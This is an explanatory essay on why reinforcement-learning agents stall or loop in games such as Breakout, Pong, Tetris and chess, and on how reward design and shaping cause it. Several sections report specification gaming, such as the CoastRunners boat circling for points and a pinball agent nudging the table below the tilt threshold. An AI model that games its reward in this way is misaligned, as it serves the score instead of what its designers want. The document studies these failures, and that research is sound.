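The shift does not depend on where the bricks are, so the program got out of its loop by varying its returns, without aiming at anything. A program therefore stalls only if it cannot aim and its returns are regular enough to repeat.

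Codex next improved the paddle's returns by changing how it chases a fast, low ball, which raised the score from 507 to 839. The last 25 points required a compromise between the two skills. On the second wall, the shift had been pulling the paddle away from the ball, so Codex made the shift shrink as the ball came closer. The final program scored the maximum of 864 in all three games.

### What the length of feedback changed

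Codex could find the loop because it could follow a long game to its end. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, the language model received only 300 steps of Breakout, or 20 seconds of play, before each revision of the program. It also received a short written comment based on the score from a longer game of about 4,000 steps.

Those comments were all about returning the ball. At 320 points, the model received the comment that the program was doing well and was only 30 points from winning, although the maximum is 864. The researchers set the 350-point target low to suit the short training games. But a program stalled at 387 points would have received praise and advice to keep returning the ball.

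The best program scored 353. It has a rule for aiming, which searches the rows of bricks for gaps and can move the paddle towards the nearest one, but the rule applies only while the ball is up near the bricks. Once the ball is lower, the program moves the paddle towards the predicted landing point plus or minus 3 pixels, depending on which way the ball is travelling. The bricks can therefore affect the return only through where the paddle was waiting.

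The study tested longer feedback only in Pong. The best score was 7 when the feedback came from short games alone, and 21, a perfect score, when it also covered a full game. The full-game feedback included advice tailored to the score, so the extra length may not explain the whole difference.

Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, tested the effect of the length of play more directly. In one condition, the language model revised the program after seeing a single action and its immediate reward. In the other, it saw a longer stretch of play (300 steps in Breakout). The starting program was deliberately vague, so that the model "must discover both reliable returns and useful targeting behavior".

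The researchers ran five trials of each condition in eight games. The longer stretches gave better results in Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Asterix, and the single steps did better in the other four. The Breakout result makes sense because the ball takes many steps to travel from the paddle to the wall, so a model given one step at a time cannot connect a return with the brick it breaks.

Some of the resulting Breakout code does more than return the ball. In an excerpt that Nie and colleagues print, the program looks for gaps in the top two rows of bricks and shifts the paddle's target by 4 pixels to send the ball towards a high brick. But the experiment measured only scores, which longer feedback could also have raised by showing the model more missed balls, so it does not establish that the model learned to aim better.

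Even 300 steps may be too few to reveal a stall. During the first 20 seconds of a game, the wall is nearly full and returning the ball is enough. The 2025 study noted that its short training games mostly involved the lower bricks, while its evaluation games also reached the upper ones, which send the ball back faster. Longer records would cover more of the game, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

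The instructions given with the feedback can also hide a stall. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs for six Atari games and revise them after each episode. They prompted the model to study the moments just before a death, where, according to the prompt, the program chose wrong, but a stalled game has no death to study. Their Breakout programs beat a PPO agent trained for 100,000 steps and lost to one trained for 20 million. The researchers do not say whether stalling contributed to the gap.

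### Why the Breakout stall is a learning failure

Under Breakout's ordinary score, no policy does worse from a given position than one that stalls for ever, since no reward is negative and the stall has a value of 0. A policy with probability p of breaking another brick k decisions later has a value of at least

p × γᵏ

which may be tiny but is always above 0. With an even chance of a brick after 400 decisions and γ = 0.99, it is about 0.009.

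Even missing the ball on purpose would be better than stalling if the agent had another ball left, because the next serve would give it a new chance to hit a brick. On its last ball, missing and stalling are both worth 0.

This makes Zahavy and colleagues' term "local optimum" slightly misleading. If one stray move is enough to escape, an agent that draws its actions at random can raise its expected return by making that move a little more likely. If escape takes two stray moves, each with a small probability ε, the gain is proportional to ε² and almost disappears when ε is near 0. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, a small change in the estimates usually leaves its play unchanged. The stall is better described as a plateau, because the agent would lose nothing by changing its policy, but small changes bring too little reward to guide learning.

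As long as losing a ball carries no penalty, the ordinary Breakout score gives the agent no incentive to stall. In that case, the agent stalls because it has not learned how to reach the remaining bricks.

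## When the reward makes stalling as good as finishing, or better

Many games, unlike ordinary Breakout, penalize failed attempts, and researchers sometimes add a penalty of their own. If an agent can avoid the penalty by never trying, stalling may be its best strategy.

### The chance of success an attempt needs

Suppose an agent can either keep a game going safely for ever, earning nothing, or make an attempt to finish it. The attempt succeeds with probability p and earns R. If it fails, it costs L. On average the attempt is worth

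pR − (1 − p)L

Stalling is worth 0, so it is the better choice whenever that amount is negative, which happens when

p < L / (R + L)

If a win scores 1 and a failure scores −1, the threshold is 1/2, so the agent should try to win whenever its chance of success is better than even. If a failure scores −5, the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 83%. An agent that succeeds four times in five would average 0.6 points per attempt under the first reward and −0.2 under the second, so it should play to win under the first and stall under the second, even though its skill is the same.

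With L = 0, as in ordinary Breakout, the threshold is 0, so any chance of success justifies an attempt.

Nguyen and colleagues' "life safeguard" policy lost a point for every missed ball, which set a higher threshold for taking a risk. If a brick is also worth 1 point, an agent on its last ball should try for a difficult last brick only if it is more likely to hit the brick than to miss the ball. The penalty could therefore explain some of that policy's extra stalling. The calculation is less clear when the agent has balls to spare, because a miss also brings a new serve.

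### Postponed penalties and rewards for staying alive

Discounting encourages an agent to collect rewards early and put off penalties. A penalty of L that arrives after t steps counts as only −γᵗL. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 counts as −0.37 after 100 steps and −0.007 after 500. An agent that will eventually lose can nearly erase the loss from its return by delaying it for a minute.

A stall therefore doesn't have to be safe for ever. Suppose the agent has a probability q of slipping at each step of the stall, which costs L and ends the game. The value V of stalling is then

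V = −qL + (1 − q)γV, so V = −qL / (1 − γ(1 − q))

Suppose a stalling agent has a q = 0.001 chance of slipping and losing at each step, the penalty for losing is L = 1, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. The value of stalling, V, is then about −0.09. The agent will almost certainly slip within a few thousand steps, but discounting shrinks the expected penalty to less than a tenth of L. If a win earns 1, trying to win is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 45%, only slightly lower than the 50% needed if the agent could stall forever without slipping.

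The threshold also rises if winning takes longer than losing. If a win takes 100 steps and a loss takes 20, with R = L = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted value of the win is 0.37 and that of the loss is −0.82. The agent should then try to win only if its chance of winning is above 69%.

Some designers give the agent a small reward b for every step it stays in play. An agent that stays in play for ever collects

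b + γb + γ²b + … = b / (1 − γ)

A survival reward of b per step, collected forever, has a discounted value of b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100b, so a survival reward of 0.01 per step is worth as much as a win that earns 1. With γ = 0.999 it is worth ten such wins. If winning ends the survival reward, the agent should take even a certain win only when the reward for winning, R, is greater than b/(1 − γ). The number of steps the win takes makes no difference, because the agent also collects b during those steps.

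For an attempt that might fail, stalling is better when

p < (L + b/(1 − γ)) / (R + L)

With R = L = 1, γ = 0.99 and b = 0.005, the threshold is 75%, compared with 50% without the survival reward. An agent that prolongs the game to collect this reward is, strictly speaking, in a reward-collecting loop rather than a stall, though the two look the same to someone watching the game.

The formula b/(1 − γ) holds only if the agent is certain to survive. If it survives each step with probability s, the rewards are worth b/(1 − γs). With s and γ both at 0.99, this value is about half as large.

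### Pong agents that kept the ball in play

The most thorough experiment on rewards of this kind used Pong. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) trained two DQN agents against each other and varied the reward for scoring. Each agent had its own network and saw only the screen. It could move up, move down, stand still or press fire to serve the ball.

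Whenever an agent let the ball past, it received −1 and its opponent received ρ, which the researchers set at various values from 1 down to −1. The game is ordinary Pong when ρ = 1. At ρ = −1, both agents lose a point whenever either misses, so the best they can do is keep the ball in play.

The agents trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 steps, or 12.5 million steps, under each reward. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the training signal was equally strong in every case. After each epoch they had the agents play ten games to 21 points, with 1% of actions chosen at random, and took three measurements:

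- how many times the ball bounced off a paddle per point, which gives the length of the rallies
- how many times it bounced off a wall per paddle bounce, which is high when the agents hit the ball at sharp angles
- how many steps passed before the agent that had just scored served again

Under ordinary scoring, rallies grew longer as the agents improved. The ball bounced off a wall about once per return, and the agents learned to serve promptly.

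With ρ = −1 the rallies also became longer, but wall bounces fell towards zero because the agents passed the ball straight across the screen. In some rallies both agents moved to the upper edge and hit the ball back and forth horizontally. Their random actions disrupted their play less there, because a paddle at the edge can move in only one direction, and the agent moved it back on the next step. According to Tampuu and colleagues, the agents reached these positions in every game, though not in every rally, and could then keep the ball in play indefinitely.

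This horizontal rally is a stall, since either agent could try to win the point. It resembles the vertical ball in Breakout, but here stalling was the best the agents could do under the reward.

The researchers expected the agents to cooperate more as ρ fell. Rallies did become much longer at ρ = −0.75, where the agents sometimes found the horizontal rally, though in two of the ten games they never did. The paper's text gives this value of ρ as 0.75, but the figure caption has −0.75, which must be right because at 0.75 an agent would still gain by scoring.

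In *How friendly is your AI?*, a popular article about the experiment on Robohub, the researchers describe the change from competition to cooperation as smooth, which seems inconsistent with the jump in rally length. The random seeds for the ten games at each setting differed only in testing, so another pair of agents trained the same way might have switched at a different value of ρ.

### Agents that never serve

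The cooperative agents had an even safer option than a long rally, which was not to start one. For every ρ of 0 or below, the agents took about 400 steps on average to serve. This is the wait one would expect if they never chose to serve at all. One action in 100 was random, and one random action in four was fire, so the chance of an accidental serve at each step was

0.01 × 1/4 = 0.0025

and the average wait was 1/0.0025 = 400 steps, or about 27 seconds. In an edition of Pong with a two-second limit on serving, the agents would have lost the point long before.

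The agents became good at rallying, even though they would not serve, because they chose actions at random more often during training and sometimes served by accident. They chose at random all the time at first, and 5% of the time after the first million steps. At 5%, an accidental serve comes about every 80 steps, which gave the agents plenty of rallies to learn from.

The threshold formula accounts for most of these results. Serving starts a rally that earns ρ if the agent wins and costs 1 if it loses, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 1/(1 + ρ):

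| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Chance of winning needed to justify serving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 80% |
| 0 | 100% |
| Below 0 | No chance is high enough |

Two equally good agents each win half the rallies, so by this reasoning they should refuse to serve whenever ρ is below 1. Yet the agents with a positive ρ did serve, though more slowly as ρ fell. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that serving can still be right in some situations, such as when the opponent is badly placed.

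Overconfidence may have contributed, since an agent that overrates its chances will serve when it would do better to wait. In ordinary Pong, two equal players should expect a return of about 0, but both agents' networks predicted about 0.5 in most situations. The researchers attribute this to a known bias in the learning algorithm.

The researchers also argue that once the ball is in play, an agent with ρ = 0 should always try to score. Scoring earns nothing, but it removes the danger of conceding, and the scorer can then refuse to serve. This is right if the rally is risky, but if both agents can keep the ball in play as safely as they did at the upper edge, attacking only adds risk. With ρ between −1 and 0, a safe rally is clearly best, but an agent that can't keep one going should try to score, since the penalty for scoring is smaller than the penalty for conceding.

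Agents can learn not to serve even under a game's normal scoring. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report that agents learn to do nothing in the Atari games Tennis and Pitfall, where random exploration brings far more penalties than rewards. In Tennis, for example, they don't serve.

A beginner at Tennis is well below the threshold. If the reward is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one, an agent that wins one rally in 20 loses 0.9 per rally on average and does better by holding on to the ball. But its chance of winning depends on practice, which it no longer gets once it stops serving. Stalling is the best policy at its present skill, even though a trained player would score well by serving. In Pong with ρ ≤ 0, by contrast, no amount of practice would make serving worthwhile.

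A time cap doesn't solve the problem. Researchers introduced caps partly to make sure such games end, but agents still learn to do nothing when there is one, according to Toromanoff and colleagues. The reward makes this expected, because an agent that stands still until the cap scores 0, which beats a negative score. Toromanoff and colleagues mention these agents only in passing and don't report how many never served.

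A Breakout agent that never presses fire looks much the same on the screen, but its reward gives it no reason to wait.

### The program that paused Tetris

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy built a system that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console. One program uses a recording of a person playing to find values in the console's memory that tend to increase, such as the score or the player's position in a level. A second program searches for button presses that increase those values further.

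The search works on a saved copy of the game. The program tries about 40 possible continuations, each up to 800 frames (13 seconds) long, and scores each one by how the chosen memory values change. It then plays the best next ten frames (a sixth of a second) and searches again.

The program played Super Mario Bros. well but did badly in Tetris, where the player fits falling pieces together into complete rows. It stacked the pieces carelessly, perhaps because each piece it placed earned a few points, and never completed a row. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

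Pausing was the best option the search could find, since any further play would have ended the game. Pausing may also have counted as progress. When the program paused another game, Bubble Bobble, Murphy suspected that some memory values were still going up, such as the one that tracks the position in the music. If so, the program was collecting a small, unintended reward for surviving.

The program had no better continuation to wait for when it paused Tetris, but pausing was useful in Bubble Bobble. There it waited about a thousand frames until it found a promising continuation, then resumed play and killed three monsters.

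The program that paused Tetris had no trained policy, though people often mention it alongside trained agents. It learned its objective from the recording and chose its moves by trying them in the emulator. The pause is therefore evidence about what the objective favoured, but not about what reinforcement learning would do with the same objective. It also falls just outside the definition of a stall, because by then the program could avoid losing only by staying paused.

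### Table tennis robots that were paid to rally

Some rewards can make agents keep a ball in play for ever, but a very long rally is not always a stall, as experiments with robot table tennis show. In *Hierarchical Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Learning of Robot Table Tennis Through Self-Play*, Mahjourian, Miikkulainen and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robot arms to play against copies of themselves under two rewards.

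The cooperative reward gave a point for each hit and another for each ball that landed on the other side of the table, so the two robots together could earn up to 4 points per exchange. The competitive reward gave 1 point for winning the rally and 0.1 for touching the ball or landing it on the other side.

The researchers also compared a version of the robot that could use only the kinds of stroke people had demonstrated with one that could hit the ball in any way. In 240 test games, the cooperative robots limited to human strokes averaged 17 exchanges per rally, and their longest rally was 124. The robots with free strokes had learned to hit slow, high balls that were easy to return, and they averaged 112 exchanges and reached 600.

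Under the competitive reward, rallies became shorter during training. The robots limited to human strokes shortened their rallies from about four exchanges to 2.5 by hitting hard or aiming near the edges of the table. Those with free strokes soon needed only about one exchange, because they learned to bounce the ball over the opponent's reach.

The long cooperative rallies do not count as stalls, because they were what the researchers wanted. There was no match to win, and each exchange was progress. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) also treats long rallies as a success. Two copies of a humanoid robot's policy played each other in simulation, and the researchers took rallies of up to 25 returns as a sign that the policy was robust.

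In the competitive setting, the robots learned to attack, which is harder to reconcile with the formula for survival rewards. If a robot received 0.1 for touching the ball and another 0.1 for landing it, it would earn up to 0.2 per exchange in a rally. Games in training stopped after ten exchanges, so each robot could earn 2 points from a full rally, twice the reward for winning.

The likely reason is that a robot could not be sure the rally would last. Early in training, the robots with human strokes averaged four exchanges per rally, over which the small rewards add up to at most 0.8 points. A robot that can win with its next strike gets 1 point immediately, and a robot that doesn't attack may face an opponent that does. The free-stroke robots had even less reason to prolong the rally, since theirs lasted only about one exchange at the start. A survival reward favours stalling only to the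 extent that the agent can expect to survive, which in a two-player game also depends on the opponent.

### Pong agents that scored without being paid for it

A different Pong experiment rewarded agents directly for keeping the ball in play, and they still won points. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, divided the screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's paddle. They assigned each region a reward of 0 or 1 for every step the ball spent there, which gives eight possible combinations.

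The researchers trained a DQN agent with each reward and tested it after every million steps from 2 million to 9 million. Each test lasted 100,000 steps. The averages over the eight tests for some of the rewards, and for an agent that acted at random, were:

| Where the ball earned a reward | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| Between the paddles | 86 | 466 | 187 |
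| Behind the opponent or between the paddles | 180 | 370 | 187 |
| Everywhere | 6 | 1,321 | 76 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| (Random actions) | 64 | 981 | 96 |

An agent rewarded only while the ball is between the paddles gains nothing by scoring, because the reward stops when either side misses. An endless rally would earn it the most reward, but its rallies ended after 187 steps on average. It also won more points than the random player did, and a larger share of the points it played (16% compared with 6%).

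The agent controlled only one paddle, and it probably scored as a by-product of returning the ball, because each return gave the opponent another chance to miss. Muszyński and colleagues conclude that rewarding an agent for keeping the ball between the paddles is enough for it to learn to score some points, as long as it has no incentive to lose.

The agent also lost more than five points for each one it won, so it was far from able to rally indefinitely. Stalling in Pong requires both the agent and its opponent to return every ball. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that a survival reward can make stalling the best policy, but it shows that one cannot infer an agent's behaviour from the reward alone.

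The agent rewarded at every step, wherever the ball was, did almost as badly as the one with no reward. It was rewarded whether it hit the ball or missed, so it had nothing to gain by playing well. A per-step reward encourages survival only if it stops when the agent fails. In most games it does, because failure ends the episode, but in Pong play continues after a lost point. For the agent rewarded only while the ball was between the paddles, a miss stopped the rewards, but only until the next serve. Its incentive to avoid missing was therefore weaker than b/(1 − γ) would suggest.

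### Won chess endgames left unfinished

Stalling can also be exactly as good as finishing. In chess, the best-known example, a win counts the same whether it takes 40 moves or 140. A program that is sure to win either way gets no extra reward for winning sooner, so it may move its pieces back and forth without getting any closer to checkmate.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates the likely result of a position, and a search uses those estimates to choose a move. Players noticed that Leela often took a long time to finish games it had already won, which they called "shuffling".

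In *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, a discussion on a chess forum, one participant blamed the scoring for Leela's failure to finish won games cleanly. He argued that if a win in 100 moves were worth 1 point, a win in 90 moves 1.1 and a win in 80 moves 1.2, Leela would learn to give checkmate earlier.

The rules of chess limit shuffling. A player can claim a draw if the same position occurs three times, or if each side makes 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. As either limit gets close, winning later is no longer as good as winning now, because more delay would let the opponent claim a draw. In *Leela endgame training?*, another forum discussion, a user called nabildanial describes a version of Leela that moved its pieces around in won endgames and began to make progress just before the 50-move limit.

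Nabildanial thought the cause was a change in the training. The developers had started using endgame tablebases, which are databases of completely solved positions, to correct the results of training games. If a training game counts as won as soon as it reaches a position that the tablebase lists as won, later moves cannot affect the result. The network then learns that the position is winning but gets little guidance on how to win it.

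The Leela Chess Zero project described a related problem in *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018). Leela could look up in a tablebase whether certain positions were won, drawn or lost, but not how to make progress in them. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, it would sometimes give up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as a certain win. It then had to play that position by itself, and sometimes drew or even lost.

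Giving up material for a 1% gain makes sense only if the program can play the new position perfectly. A table of results lists an easy win and a very difficult one as equal, but a player that makes mistakes is more likely to miss the difficult one.

Not everyone considered this style of play a weakness. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a thread started by the user 123 on the project's mailing list, Dietrich Kappe said Leela's endgame results were good and the games were "just ugly". glbchess64 explained that Leela gives away pieces when it calculates that this won't change the result.

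Others thought that Leela also lacked skill. Jack Lo reported that a Leela network had solved 64 of 100 endgame problems, while Stockfish, a leading rival, had solved 97, but other contributors pointed out that the network was out of date. A program that shuffles because stalling and finishing earn the same reward should still win before the 50-move limit, whereas one that doesn't know how to win will often let the game end in a draw.

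Ties in value between moves can also hurt an agent in drawn positions. Warren Smith mentioned a tournament game in which Leela gave up its queen in a position he believed was drawn both before and after the move. The sacrifice made no difference against a perfect opponent, but it threw away the chance to win if a fallible opponent made a mistake.

Discounting would break the tie between a quick win and a slow one, but it would also change other decisions. With γ = 0.99 per move, a certain win in 60 moves is worth 0.55 and a 65% chance of winning in 10 moves is worth 0.59, so the program would choose the gamble over the certain win.

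Leela Chess Zero's developers chose a more limited solution. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. According to *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), a study of Leela's endgame play, the original AlphaZero, on which Leela is modelled, had no such output. The developers hoped the search would use the prediction to win in fewer moves. They also planned to use it in training games, so that the network would learn to shuffle less even when the search did not use the prediction.

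Leela Chess Zero gives little weight to its prediction of the game's length, according to its *Engine parameters*. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. By default, it considers the length of the game only when the rating is above 0.80 or below −0.80, and the bonus for a shorter win is at most 0.03. Leela will therefore choose the faster of two moves that are about equally good, but it won't give up much of its chance of winning to save time. When it is losing, it prefers the longer game.

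## Whether stalling counts as specification gaming

Specification gaming usually means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. The Pong agents that don't serve fit this definition, because they are doing as well as their reward allows. The Breakout agent does not fit it, because it stalls even though finishing would earn it more. This difference affects the remedy, since a different reward could get the Pong agents to serve, but the Breakout agent's reward already favours finishing.

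### Two definitions and a test

Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, combines several earlier lists of unintended behaviours. She describes gaming as a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but doesn't solve the problem the designer had in mind. She admits the category is somewhat vague, but limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

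Two years later the list had about 60 entries, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), written for the AI company DeepMind, gave almost the same definition. One of its examples is a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

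Both definitions have two parts. The behaviour must do well on the objective as written, and the designer must not have wanted it. Few designers want a stall, so most of the disagreement will be about the first part, which one can check by comparing returns. A stall passes the test if, under the reward as written,

expected return of the stall ≥ expected return of the intended play

If it passes, the fault is in the reward. If it fails, the agent has done badly by the designer's own measure, and the stall is one of the suboptimal solutions that Krakovna leaves out. For the stalls described so far, the comparison gives these results:

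| Behaviour | Its return | Return of the intended play | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: returning the ball vertically for ever | 0 | Above 0 | No |
| Breakout: never pressing fire | 0 | Above 0 | No |
| Pong with no reward for scoring: refusing to serve | 0 | At most 0 | Yes |
| Chess: shuffling in a won endgame | A win | A win | Yes, if the program still wins |
| Tennis: refusing to serve | 0 | Below 0 for a beginner, above 0 for a trained player | Depends on the player |

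The chess result is a tie, which makes it a weak example of gaming. Leela exploits nothing when it shuffles.

For Tennis, the designer presumably wanted the agent to play well, so the fair comparison is with a trained player. Refusing to serve fails the test because a trained player would earn more reward. But the reward may still be a poor one to learn from, since the penalties for losing points discouraged the agent from practising, and changing it might help.

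The result also depends on where the comparison begins. The program that paused Tetris passes if the comparison begins at the pause, when every other continuation it could find ended the game. It probably fails if the comparison begins with the first piece, because completing rows would have raised the score.

Krakovna and colleagues expect gaming to become a bigger problem as algorithms improve, because stronger algorithms can find loopholes that weaker ones miss. Stalls that don't count as gaming should become rarer with better algorithms.

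### Loops that keep earning reward

In one of the best-known examples of specification gaming, the agent loops rather than stalls. Players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners score by hitting targets along the course, and get no direct reward for moving along it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to maximise the score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

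According to OpenAI, this was also more than a boat could score by finishing the course normally, so the circling easily passes the test. The company had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games because it assumed the score would reflect finishing the race.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward given on the way to a goal, and say that it changed which policy was best. OpenAI's own account mentions no separate reward for finishing, so the targets seem to have been the whole objective. The practical result is the same, but the mistake is different, because OpenAI adopted the game's existing score rather than designing a faulty bonus.

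Other reward-collecting loops produce low scores. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in some Atari games the agent quickly discovers a loop that gives a small, steady reward and stays in it throughout training. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent collected the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out, never reaching a good score. The researchers saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, and they call these loops sub-optimal.

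The Bank Heist loop therefore fails the test when measured by the game's score. But the agents learned from a modified version of that score. Like many others, Toromanoff and colleagues clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes many small rewards worth more than one large one. The effect is clearest in Bowling, where ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300. Clipping reduces that to 1, so an agent earns more by knocking the pins down one at a time, and it learns to avoid strikes and spares. Avoiding strikes passes the test only when measured by the clipped reward.

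Reward clipping may also have affected some of the loops. The Kangaroo agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of exploration, but they add that changing level may earn a larger reward, which clipping would reduce to the same size as the others. Without the clipped returns for both looping and advancing, we can't tell whether the Kangaroo loop was a poor solution or the best one available to the agent.

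One could object that the test is too strict about such cases. Krakovna and colleagues also describe an agent finding a shortcut to "lots of reward" without completing the task, which doesn't require it to match the intended play. On that looser reading, the Bank Heist loop is gaming, because the agent relies on a bonus that the designer never meant it to collect repeatedly. The stalled Breakout agent still would not qualify, since it collects no reward.

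### A pinball agent that nudges the table

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps showing which parts of the screen influenced an agent's choices. One of their agents played the Atari game Video Pinball, in which the player can hit the ball with flippers or nudge the table. After long training, its heatmaps concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches and no longer included the flippers.

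The pinball agent nudged the table until the ball had rolled into a scoring switch four times, which activated a multiplier. It then kept nudging so that the ball passed back and forth over a switch, scoring indefinitely without needing the flippers. Pinball machines penalise rough handling by tilting, but the agent had learned to stay below the tilt threshold in the Atari software.

This agent meets two of the three conditions for a stall, because it avoids losing and the ball, table and switch keep returning to the same positions. It doesn't meet the third, which is a lack of progress. Pinball has no wall to clear or opponent to beat, so the only progress is a higher score, and the agent's score rises steadily.

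Whether it is gaming is harder to settle. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the behaviour rational if only the score matters, but say that people would consider it cheating and that a real pinball machine would probably tilt. Krakovna and colleagues allow for both views. They argue that if researchers use Atari games to test how well an algorithm can maximise a given objective, it doesn't matter whether the agent exploits a loophole, and success may even be a good sign. It becomes a problem when someone wants the intended outcome, in this case an agent that can play pinball.

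Endless scoring can make it hard to compare algorithms, though. Toromanoff and colleagues note that three leading agents have almost identical published scores in Video Pinball because all three were still playing when the 30-minute time cap ended the game.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Rewards that designers add to make learning easier can also create a loop that the agent repeats to collect more reward. Adding such rewards is called reward shaping, and it is tempting when the task reward comes only at the end of a long task. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent trains on the task reward plus the extra reward, but the designer still judges it by the task reward alone.

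The standard example is an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They first rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper that Klassen (2016) quotes in a lecture also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

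Parr's lecture on the same theory, *Shaping* (2024), tells the bicycle story with a reward for balancing, which doesn't match the passage that Klassen quotes. Parr's other example is a robot footballer that is rewarded for scoring goals and gets an extra reward for reaching the ball. The robot "vibrates" next to the ball, touching it continually and never trying to score. Murphy describes the same failure as switching between two states, one in contact with the ball and one not. Rewarding a Breakout agent for every return would create a similar risk, because the vertical stall would then earn reward on every bounce.

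Klassen works through a small example without discounting. Four positions lie in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each move between positions costs 1, and the move into the goal earns 100, so going straight there from the first position is worth

−1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97

Now the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right except the one that reaches the goal. A step right scores −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back scores −1, so each round trip now gains 1 instead of losing 2. The direct route scores 106, but an agent that moves back and forth for long enough can score any amount.

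### Why a closed loop cannot profit from a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, with γ = 1, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 9. A step right still earns an extra 3, but a step left now loses an extra 3. A step right followed by a step left therefore totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added any extra reward.

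The same cancellation happens in any loop. Take a loop of three moves from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, where s₃ is the starting state s₀ again. With the discount included, the extra rewards are

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

When these are added together, every term in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For a loop of n moves, only the ends remain:

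γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) = −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀)

Without discounting, the total shaping reward from a loop is zero. With discounting, it can be slightly positive, because designers often use negative potentials such as minus the distance to the goal. If Φ(s₀) = −1, γ = 0.99 and the loop takes six moves, one round gives about 0.06. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward.

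The loop still gives the agent no advantage. If it goes round for ever, the extra rewards add up to

−(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s₀) × (1 + γⁿ + γ²ⁿ + …) = −Φ(s₀)

An agent that reaches the goal also collects −Φ(s₀) in shaping rewards, provided the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends. Every policy gets the same total from a given starting state, so these rewards cannot change which policy is best. A stall that fails the test without shaping therefore also fails it with this kind of shaping.

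Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward by a positive factor, no extra reward is safe in general unless it is potential-based, although other forms may be harmless in a particular game. They trace several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that were not potential-based.

### Loops that pay and loops that don't

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) directly compared the two kinds of bonus by training PPO agents to cross a small grid to a goal in the opposite corner. The agents could see only the squares near them. A barrier with a single gap blocked the way, made of wall in one task and lava in the other. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. Each run lasted 3 million steps, and an episode timed out after 324 steps.

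The unsafe bonus rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal in a straight line and charged nothing for moving away, much like the bicycle's reward. Shuttling between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 a round. Repeated for ever, with γ = 0.99, that is worth

0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

which is about as much as the agent can expect from reaching the goal, bonuses included.

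None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task. When the agents always took their most probable action, they looped in nearly every episode. Without any bonus, 19 of 20 runs learned to reach the goal at least some of the time. An episode that timed out under the unsafe bonus collected 11.0 to 11.5 in extra reward before discounting. When the researchers used the same distance as a potential, a timed-out episode collected 2.05 to 2.50.

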